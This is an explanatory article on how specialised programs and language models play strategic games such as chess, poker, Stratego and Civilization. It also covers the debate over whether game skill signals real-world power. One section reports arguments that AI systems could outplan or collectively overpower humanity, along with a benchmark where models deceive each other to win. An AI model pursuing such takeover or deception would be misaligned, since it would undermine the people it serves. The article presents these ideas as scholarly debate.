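# Strategic play and long-range planning by language models in games and negotiations

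## Strategic games and the specialised programs that mastered them

Strategic play means choosing actions when the result also depends on what other players choose, as chess players, auction bidders and governments in a crisis do. Long-range planning means making a move now for the sake of a position many moves later. Games test both skills under rules that anyone can reproduce, and they end with a score, which is why AI researchers have used them as benchmarks since the field began.

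For decades, researchers studied strategic play using specialised programs built or trained for one game or a family of games. More recently they have turned to general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from broad text and many kinds of task rather than being designed around a single game. These models have played chess, poker, Diplomacy (a board game of alliances), Werewolf (a party game of hidden roles), Pokémon and Civilization. They have also haggled over prices and led states in simulated crises. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what strong play is and how the earlier programs achieved it.

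### What games demand of a player

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, both players see the whole position. In a game of imperfect information, something relevant is hidden, such as an opponent's cards or the lowest price a seller would accept. The amount of hidden information varies widely. A player of Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands. In Stratego, a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025).

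Games also differ in how much the players' interests conflict. Chess is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Bargaining is a mixed-motive game, in which players can gain by both cooperating and competing. A buyer and seller, for example, both want a deal but disagree about the price. Games vary in length and goals too.

| Game | What a player sees | Interests | Length | Goal |
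|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | Everything | Opposed | Dozens to hundreds of moves | Fixed by the rules |
| Texas hold'em | Own cards and the shared cards | Opposed | A few bets per hand | Fixed by the rules |
| Stratego | Where enemy pieces stand, but not what they are | Opposed | Often hundreds of moves | Fixed by the rules |
| Diplomacy | The whole board, but not other players' private talks | Mixed | Many rounds of talks and orders | Fixed, but hard to reach without allies |
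| Pokémon | The surroundings on the screen | One player against the game | Thousands of button presses | A story to finish, by a fairly free route |
| Minecraft | The surroundings | Up to the players | No set end | Largely the player's choice |

### Equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates what it means to play a game of hidden choices well. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the opponent gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game.

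No other reply does better, so the rock-heavy strategy has an exploitability of 0.25. Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy than against equilibrium play. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In this game, both players throw each shape at random a third of the time, and an opponent wins nothing on average against that strategy.

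Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) why equilibrium strategies matter so much in two-player zero-sum games. A player who follows one cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as neither side has a built-in advantage. But an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, it wins nothing on average, even against a player who favours rock. Always throwing paper beats that player, but it has an exploitability of a full point a game, because the opponent can switch to scissors. In more complex games, an equilibrium strategy can also win, because opponents make mistakes that lose them points against it.

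With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such equilibria, so players who each pick one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced. Because no single strategy is safe against everyone, Brown and Sandholm settled for the practical goal of consistently beating strong humans.

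Measuring exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible reply to a strategy, and no computer can do that in a large game. The usual substitute is a long match against experts who have time to look for weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm note, for example, that AI systems beat top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that humans learned to beat them after more practice. Researchers have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs too.

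### Elo ratings

Chess players and AI researchers both express playing strength as an Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the formula predicts the share of points the stronger player will score, with a draw counting as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. Equally rated players expect 50% each, and a 400-point gap gives the stronger player about 91%.

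The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Ratings from a tournament among language models alone therefore show which model is stronger and by how much, but not whether the models play like beginners or masters. Ratings anchored to humans or engines of known strength also show how strong the models are in absolute terms.

### AlphaZero: search and self-play

The strongest specialised systems reached their level by combining search with self-play. In search, a system examines possible future moves and replies before choosing its move. In self-play, it trains on games against copies of itself.

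AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), combines search and learning in a loop. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program then simulates continuations (800 per move during training), favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has visited little. It tends to play the move that the search visited most. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to how often the search visited each move, and its estimate moves closer to the actual result. As the network improves, the search improves too and produces better training data. The loop starts from random play and uses no human games.

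For chess, the loop ran through 44 million games in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. Silver and colleagues then played AlphaZero against Stockfish, the engine that had won the 2016 computer championship, in 100 games at one minute a move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% implies a gap of about 100 Elo points by the formula above, though the many draws at this level tend to compress rating differences. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero's network made up for the smaller search by better selecting which positions to examine. At Go, AlphaZero beat a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40.

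The training method was general across games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one, and a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

### Pluribus: searching without seeing the cards

The kind of search that works in chess fails when information is hidden, as Brown and Sandholm show with rock-paper-scissors. In their example, one player chooses first, in secret, using a program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will reply with equilibrium play. Every throw then appears to be worth zero, so the program may as well throw rock every time, and an opponent who notices will always throw paper.

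When Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, searches ahead, it assumes that the other players may change their strategies beyond the point where the search stops. Each can choose among four continuations: a precomputed strategy, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on the one it has, because if it bet only with the best hand, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet.

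The precomputed strategy came from self-play. After each simulated hand, the algorithm calculated how much better or worse every other available action would have turned out, and shifted probability towards those that would have done best. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing.

In the main test, Brown and Sandholm had five professionals play 10,000 hands with one copy of Pluribus over 12 days. The five came each day from a pool of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, and the players shared $50,000 according to their results. Everyone kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study each opponent's habits, but Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents.

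Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Facebook AI calculated that if each chip had been worth a dollar, this would have come to about $5 a hand and $1,000 an hour. Luck affects poker results so much that the standard error was still 25 thousandths after 10,000 hands and a statistical correction for luck. The evidence that Pluribus was ahead is fairly good (p = 0.028), but the size of its lead is much less certain, because the range within two standard errors runs from about zero to almost 100 thousandths. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which beat them by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

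### DeepNash and Ataraxos: Stratego

Stratego took longer to master than poker. Pluribus-style search needs more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, and each player's 40 secret pieces can be arranged in too many ways for it to be feasible. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced DeepNash, which uses no search.

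Self-play can cycle in games where players' choices are hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a version that favours rock leads to one that favours paper, then one that favours scissors, then rock again. To prevent this, DeepNash's training penalises strategies for straying from a reference strategy, so that learning settles. It then repeats the process with the settled strategy as the new reference, which in theory leads to an equilibrium.

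DeepNash played Stratego at an expert level. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform where some of the strongest Stratego players compete, and reached third place in its rankings, behind two humans. It also won more than 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs.

Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford, reintroduced search. Besides the network that picks moves, it has a belief network that estimates the identities of the opponent's pieces. The belief network is easy to train through self-play because the true identities are available in every practice game. Before each move, Ataraxos samples plausible layouts from the belief network, simulates candidate moves on them for up to 40 further moves, and shifts its probabilities towards the candidates that turn out best. Even so, it averaged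 only about 1.3 seconds a move.

Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion, and won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the match to July 2025, and *Nature* carried the study in its issue of 1 October 2026. Sokota and colleagues designed the match to give Niemeijer a fair chance of finding a flaw. He played the 20 games over three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win on top of a fee. A single opponent is a narrow test, but visitors to the world championship that August did no better, winning two of 40 games.

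Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half a win, which would correspond to an Elo gap of about 300. Sokota and colleagues call Elo useful but flawed for Stratego because good players randomise heavily, which can narrow the margins between them.

Ataraxos trained on 163 million self-play games, while DeepNash had needed about 5.5 billion, as The Decoder reported. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at current prices, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). The DeepNash estimate comes from the Ataraxos team.

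### What the programs needed

All of these programs depended on training each network or strategy for one game with fixed rules, and on a simulator that could play that game very quickly. The Ataraxos simulator, for example, runs millions of board updates a second on graphics chips. Each program learned from more self-play than a human could match in a lifetime.

The same approach is still being extended to new games. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro as the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board, and Sokota and colleagues reused their methods for the card games Hanabi and *dou dizhu*. They expect practical uses wherever someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Such a simulator is hard to build when the other players are people who talk. The best-known attempt at a game of this kind, Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, reached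 human level but did not clearly surpass the best players.

### How a language model meets a game

A language model usually plays a game without a simulator or training specific to that game. It plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game state, gives it tools and notes, and carries out its moves.

Specialised systems also rely on surrounding software. AlphaZero could not make an illegal move, because its code set the probability of every illegal move to zero. DeepNash's code filtered out improbable actions and obvious blunders. A harness may or may not do the same for a language model, so the same model can score very differently with different harnesses.

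In chess, one harness may supply a diagram of the position and a list of legal moves, and let the model try again after an illegal move. Another may supply only the moves so far and count an illegal move as a loss. The second harness tests whether the model can track up to 32 pieces from a written record before it tests strategy.

How well a model plays a long game often depends mainly on memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a game with thousands of moves exceeds that limit. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the record with a summary. If the summary omits the location of a locked door, the model may spend hours looking for it again, which a harness that keeps a map can prevent.

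A model that is allowed to run code can write its own search program, or call a chess engine if the machine has one. Its rating then reflects that program's play as much as the model's own.

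## Three views of what games show about language models

People who watch the same language models play games draw different conclusions. Some see strategic skill rising quickly along with general ability. Others see models that reason well from move to move but cannot maintain a plan for long. Still others think that even perfect play would be poor evidence of what AI systems could achieve in business or politics.

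### Strategic skill is rising with general ability

In the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play one another. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google argued that models trained on the internet might have already seen the answers to ordinary benchmarks, and that a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart once they score close to 100%. Having people judge the answers avoids both problems, but people's preferences are subjective. A game has a clear winner, and it becomes harder as the opponents improve.

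Google also claims that games measure general ability, because beating an intelligent opponent takes strategic reasoning, long-term planning and the ability to adapt. It likens these to the thinking that hard problems in science and business require. Google concedes that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". But language models, unlike AlphaZero, do not specialise in one game, so when a new generation of them plays better, an improvement in general reasoning is a natural explanation.

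In February 2026 Google DeepMind added Werewolf and poker to Game Arena because people making real decisions rarely have the perfect information that chess players have. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) matched each game to a skill: chess to reasoning, Werewolf to working out who is lying, and poker to judging risk. A model that did well at all three could hardly be relying on one narrow skill. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, also cited the rise in chess ratings from the company's Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3 as a sign of "the rapid pace of model progress".

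The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion from Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which a secret evil team must protect its leader through days of questioning. The evil players have to agree on a story, keep their lies consistent, adapt them as new information comes out and sometimes sacrifice a teammate. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wins about 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. He concluded that within months the models had become much better at long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning, but he also saw limits in their long-term strategy.

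If strategic skill does rise with general ability, the consequences go well beyond games. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "strategizing" among the "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop, along with hacking, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve AI systems. Strategizing here means planning to achieve distant goals, and a system far better at it than people could outplan them in almost any contest. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might not need superhuman ability to overpower humanity, because enough of them working together at roughly the human level could do it. On his argument, how well copies of a model cooperate matters a great deal, and each of Patel's teams consists of copies of one model.

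Barak and Edelman dispute this conclusion, but in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) they give three reasons why victories at games lend it support when nobody fears a pocket calculator. First, chess and Go programs no longer need people at all. Second, even the programs' creators do not fully understand how they choose their moves. Third, reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, can teach it to accept a loss now, such as a sacrificed queen, in order to win later. The fear is that future systems will likewise accept short-term losses in the real world to pursue goals that conflict with humanity's.

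### Long-range planning lags behind

Liam Wilkinson, who builds AI tools for governments, turned to games after models did too well on his previous test, a set of 3,497 multiple-choice questions about UK legislation, parliamentary procedure and government guidance. GPT-5 scored 99.26%. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson (2026) concluded that he had "measured recall and called it reasoning". He wanted to test whether a model could keep pursuing a goal through hundreds of decisions and notice when the world had changed, which he could not do with a quiz.

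So he connected models to Civilization VI, a strategy game in which each player builds an empire over hundreds of turns. Small decisions compound, as they do in government, where a health policy that looks brilliant today might contribute to a housing crisis in 15 years. The game also has six ways to win, so a player has to decide which one to pursue and watch for rivals who are close to winning in another way.

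Wilkinson traces many of the models' failures to how they perceive the game. A human player takes in the map, notifications and army movements without trying. A model that plays through software tools learns only what it asks for. An enemy soldier may be standing two tiles from its city, but the model will not know unless it requests a report on its units. Wilkinson calls this the "sensorium effect". To notice a threat, the model has to remember to check for one while it is busy with other tasks and has no sign of danger.

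In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) advised models to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. The models also carried out only about half to two-thirds of their written plans within ten turns. Andrews and colleagues suggest that better reasoning alone may not make models reliable over long periods. They add that the models had the tools and the advice, so the lapses show that the models departed from instructions, not that they lacked the ability to follow them.

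Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, studied another part of long-range play, learning from experience. People usually get better at a new job with practice. An AI system that could do the same would be much more useful, but also harder to check for dangerous abilities before release, because it could acquire them afterwards. To test whether models can learn this way, Epoch had them play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose it because models were unlikely to know it from training and could play it through text, and because it requires both strategy and tactics.

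Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported on 1 July that the models took notes and played the game up to 30 times without improving. Epoch took this as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of material and tasks they were trained on. It thought that AI companies could plausibly raise the scores by training models on such games, and had probably just not made it a priority. It also concluded that extra computing time does not overcome every weakness, since the models failed to improve despite having a clear score to aim for and many attempts. Epoch acknowledged that a different set-up might have led the models to play better.

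Leading models have averaged above the median human score since the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two. Epoch describes the overall improvement in learning as modest. Someone who holds that planning lags can therefore still argue that models learn slowly from practice, but no longer that they don't learn at all.

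### Skill at games says little about power

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are willing to assume that AI systems will one day far outperform people in many fields, but they doubt that this would put them in charge of companies or countries. Their argument separates short-term goals, whose solutions can be tested in advance, from long-term goals. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, and a programmer can check software against its specification, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. By this definition, winning at chess is a short-term goal, however many moves ahead the player looks.

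Barak and Edelman mainly argue that extra intelligence brings smaller gains the further ahead one plans. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats simple rules over the next few days, but uncertainty grows with time until the model does no better than the rules. They expect companies and countries to become unpredictable in a similar way, because both contain many people who react to one another. If they are right, an elaborate plan of moves and counter-moves, which might win a chess game, would lose its advantage before it had time to work.

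Barak and Edelman find some support in people's careers. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above it. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average. They accept that intelligence is more than test scores, but think processing information quickly is the main advantage AI systems would have over people.

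Slow feedback also makes long-term strategy hard to learn. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a project, and every step carries a 1% risk of a dead end. It would complete a 100-step project 37% of the time (0.99^100), but a 1,000-step project only about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero could avoid much of this difficulty because chess allows a limited number of moves and a program can return to any position to try another one, whereas nobody can rerun a decade of a company's history.

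Barak and Edelman also think it is wrong to frame the contest as humans against machines, because people would have AI tools of their own, including systems limited to short-term goals such as writing code or finding security flaws. They would instead compare a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a firm run entirely by AI. The all-AI firm might propose a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice, could be justified only by a vast tree of possible replies. Its board would have to trust the plan blindly, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such plans work outside games. Chess is an awkward precedent for their argument. Teams of humans and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but Barak and Edelman presume that the human would now be superfluous.

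Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reach a related position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI may transform society but that people should not treat it as a separate species. According to a summary of the paper, they think games give misleading intuitions because an advantage in speed rarely matters outside such constrained settings. They argue that people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because of accumulated tools and knowledge, not changes in biology, and that AI adds to those tools. They also predict that AI systems will not do meaningfully better than teams of people and AI at forecasting or persuasion.

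Narayanan and Kapoor later restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They explained that they chose the word "normal" to offer an alternative to the belief that superintelligence makes AI an exception among technologies, not to make light of the work of adapting to AI.

### The questions in dispute

A person could hold parts of all three views at once, believing that models are quickly learning to bluff, that they still neglect their own plans, and that neither fact has much bearing on who will run large companies. But the views lead to different expectations on five questions.

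1. How strong are language models against specialised programs and good human players? Google hopes that they will close the gap with the specialists and eventually go further. Patel's games leave that gap unmeasured, because only language models played in them.

2. How well do models handle other minds? Bluffing, bargaining and forming alliances all depend on predicting what someone else believes and wants. Patel was impressed by how his models did this, but they were deceiving other models. Barak and Edelman suspect that intelligence soon stops helping with persuasion, and they offer the example of trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone.

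3. Can a model hold a plan over thousands of steps? Much depends on where the failures come from. If a harness that automatically reported each rival's progress were enough to prevent most of them, the weakness would be partly one of software design and could disappear quickly. Andrews and colleagues propose changes of this kind but have not tested them.

4. Has strategic skill grown as fast as coding and mathematics? If it is a product of general ability, all three should rise together. If planning is a separate weakness, the gap should persist or widen. Answers need dates, since Epoch's July finding lasted only a few months.

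5. Does skill transfer? Google uses games to stand in for science and business, Epoch for learning a new job, and Wilkinson for governing. Training on a particular game could raise a model's score without improving any of these. For Barak and Edelman, even a real gain in general planning would help less and less as the horizon grew. A reader who commented on their essay replied that an AI system would need to find only one far-sighted plan that gave it a significant advantage over people.

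## Chess and Go without a search engine

Chess is useful for comparing language models with people and specialised programs, because millions of people have ratings and engines can play at almost any level. General-purpose models have improved greatly at chess since 2023. But published ratings for a single model can differ by 1,000 points, largely because tests differ in how they present the game and handle mistakes.

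### How a language model makes a move

Most tests describe the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that lists the board row by row. The starting position looks like this:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Lower-case letters stand for black pieces, capitals for white ones, and each 8 for an empty row. The remaining characters record whose turn it is, which castling moves are still possible and a few counts. A harness may add the moves played so far, a text drawing of the board, or a list of legal moves. The model returns a move such as "e2e4" (from square e2 to square e4) or "Nf3" (knight to f3). It has no engine, so any looking ahead happens inside the model or in the reasoning it writes before answering.

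The harness then checks the move against the rules. In Kaggle Game Arena, Google's platform, the model gets the FEN string and the full record of moves but no list of legal ones. After an illegal move, the harness tells the model only that the move was invalid, and a model that fails four times in a row loses the game (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) made the task easier by letting models ask for a drawing of the board and a list of legal moves, but it gave them no record of earlier moves, and they lost after three failed attempts.

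### From 2023 to the Kaggle exhibition

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, was the first language model with a respectable chess rating. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an estimated rating of about 1,700 and notes that the model predicted the next move without reasoning in words.

In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. The best network estimated the value of each possible move and reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 on the chess site Lichess without any search. It could only play chess.

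Most general-purpose models of the time struggled to finish a game. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Models that did not reason before answering won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% by breaking the rules or the instructions. Reasoning models won 45%. They then tested some of the best models against the Dragon engine at strength levels calibrated on chess.com. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of 758, slightly above the site's average player.

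In August 2025 o3 won the exhibition tournament that launched Kaggle Game Arena, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, called the standard of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. In the game from the final that he annotated, o3 left its queen open to capture on move 12. Four moves later, Grok 4 moved its own queen to a square where a knight could attack it and the king at once, and o3 went on to win. McShane noted that the models usually opened sensibly, presumably because their training data included so much about openings, and made their serious errors later.

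### Why the ratings disagree

By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 models were well ahead on Kaggle. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 40 games and rated Gemini 3 Pro at 1,325, Gemini 3 Flash at 1,297, o3 at 1,009, GPT-5.2 at 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 236. They set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero and rated the others relative to it, so the ratings are not comparable to human ones. The ranking hardly changed when games began from 20 common openings, so Gemini's lead did not depend on one familiar opening.

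Another public leaderboard ties its ratings to Lichess Classical, the rating list for slow games on the chess site Lichess. Its fixed opponents include a player that moves at random; Maia, a family of engines trained to play like people of a given strength; and Eubos, a stronger engine. In November 2026 the leaderboard rated GPT-6 Astra at 1,996 after 61 games, with a 95% interval from 1,895 to 2,096. That converts to roughly 1,760 on the rating scale of the international chess federation (FIDE), the level of a decent club player. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 4 Carbon had higher ratings, 2,178 and 2,243, but had played only 18 and 13 games.

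*ChessBench* (2026), an analysis of a third leaderboard that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July, gives a much lower figure. The best model there was also Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1,149. Ratings for that one model therefore run from 1,149 to 1,869, which Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported from yet another board in April, and on to 2,178 or more. Three of the tests also rated o3:

| Test | What the model gets | After an illegal move | What fixes the scale | Rating of o3 |
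|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, February 2026 | FEN and all earlier moves | Three retries, then a loss | Weakest model set to 0 | 1,009 |
| Kolasani and colleagues, 2025 | Board drawing and legal moves on request | Two retries, then a loss | Dragon engine, chess.com scale | 758 (low reasoning setting) |
| Lichess-based leaderboard, November 2026 | FEN, board drawing, all earlier moves and the model's previous reasoning | One retry, then a loss | Maia, Eubos and a random mover, Lichess scale | 1,334 |

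Part of the disagreement comes only from the use of different rating scales. As explained in the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, a rating describes a player's standing within one pool of players, so a chess.com rating is not equivalent to a FIDE rating. The conversion from Lichess to FIDE alone lowers Astra's rating by more than 200 points.

The rule on illegal moves matters even when a model rarely makes them. On the Lichess-based board, 99.5% of Astra's moves were legal at the first attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one illegal move in a 40-move game is 18% (1 − 0.995^40). Astra could therefore forfeit almost a fifth of its games under a harness that ended the game at the first illegal move. Allowing one retry should prevent most of these forfeits, unless the model repeats the same mistake.

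A model's rating also depends on how much it reasons. The Lichess-based board rates Gemini 3 Pro at 1,963 with high reasoning and 623 with medium, and the high setting cost about eight times as much per game. That rating gap is larger than the one between a beginner and a strong club player, and a leaderboard that lists one number per model can hide it.

None of these ratings comes from games against people. The maintainer of the Lichess-based leaderboard expects language models to do worse against humans, who are better than engines at finding a systematic weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

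### Chess puzzles

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because the model only has to find one move in one position. For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), Epoch AI wrote a program that generated 100 new positions. The program played the first six moves of each game at random, then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searched the games for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. Epoch removed most puzzles whose answer was an obvious capture. Models get each position as a FEN string and can use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) to work out an answer.

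When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. Epoch also gave five human players 20 randomly chosen puzzles each:

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| 2000 (chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |

The human scores don't follow the ratings closely, and each player had only 20 puzzles, so chance alone could move a score by 20 percentage points. The players' puzzles were also harder than average, since AI models scored 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set. This baseline is too small to turn a model's score into a human rating, but it suggests that the models of late 2025 were behind strong players.

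Epoch re-ran the models on a revised version in October 2026, and the scores were broadly similar. An outside audit had found that several versions of Claude often used up their token budgets without answering, which the first version had counted as a wrong answer. The new harness prompts a model to continue if its reply is cut off, and requires a move when the budget runs out.

A high puzzle score also doesn't guarantee that a model can play. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter model only on positions and their best moves. It outscored C1-4B, a language model 160 times its size that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason about chess, on a set of puzzles. C1-4B later lost all 32 of its games against a range of engines.

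### Losing track of the pieces

The most characteristic failure of language models at chess is losing track of where the pieces are. A model may move a bishop through a pawn or move a piece that its opponent captured ten moves earlier. Human players often blunder, but those who know the rules rarely make illegal moves like these.

To play from a written record, a player has to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, then choose a good move. Li and Jiang (2026) trained networks on move records alone, and argue in *Tracking vs. Deciding* that these two skills need conflicting kinds of training data. A FEN string, which describes a chess position directly, removes the need to reconstruct the board. But the model must still work out what each piece can do, and to think a few moves ahead it has to track the changing board in its own reasoning.

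Models therefore make more errors as games move into unfamiliar positions. In Kaggle games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. A common mistake was leaving the king in check. The weakest models often needed more than ten retries a game, while the Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2.

A high rate of legal moves can be misleading. When *chessLLM*, a small chess-trained model, played itself, 99.22% of its moves were legal. Against Stockfish, it forfeited 24 of 60 games through illegal moves, because Stockfish quickly steered play into positions unlike those in the model's training data.

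The *ChessBench* analysis goes further and attributes weak play to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that one version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time with a list of legal moves. But a model that still makes illegal moves 27% of the time with the legal ones listed has some other problem too, perhaps with following instructions. The leaderboard's figures also fit the explanation poorly. GPT-5.4 had the best score for legal play, 0.915 against 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet Gemini's rating was 120 points higher. Keeping track of the board is necessary for good chess, but the models also differ in how well they choose among legal moves.

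### Queen, a language model with an engine's eyes

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tackles both problems with Queen, a model that joins SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, to a neural network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network reads the position, and added layers let the language model draw on the network's internal representation of the board while writing. Queen writes an explanation and recommends a move without doing any search during play.

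The Princeton team first taught the added layers to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a file, what moves are legal, and what the board will look like after up to eight more moves. Next they fine-tuned Queen on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. Then they ran a loop much like AlphaZero's, but in words. Queen proposed three moves and explained the position after each, another language model merged those explanations into one, and Queen learned to produce the merged version directly. Stockfish helped filter out bad moves. Over seven rounds, Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697.

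On the same Lichess-based scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071 and the median grandmaster 2,730. Leela's network rated 2,987 without search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, was almost 800 points below Leela's network. Queen also rated lower than that network, which is built into it.

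Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version without Leela's network, giving it a written list of every piece and its square. It lost all 32 games, which the rating method converts to 514. Novaknown compares that figure with Queen's final 2,697, but the fair comparison is with 1,782, Queen's rating at the early stage, because the researchers tested the text-only version only then. A version that kept Leela's network but skipped the training in how to read it also lost every game. Queen's strength therefore came from the engine, but the language model could use it only after learning to interpret what the engine had encoded. The text-only result also shows that a small language model can have the position of every piece and still play very badly.

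Queen was better at playing chess than at explaining its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated the use of chess ideas in Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own. Queen sometimes justified a good move with a tactic that didn't exist in the position.

### Go

Chess ratings are a poor guide to how well a language model plays Go. A Go board has 361 points, while a chessboard has 64 squares. Stones never move, but a group comes off the board when it has no empty points next to it, so a player must keep track of the empty points around many groups at once. A single stone can determine whether a large group is captured dozens of moves later.

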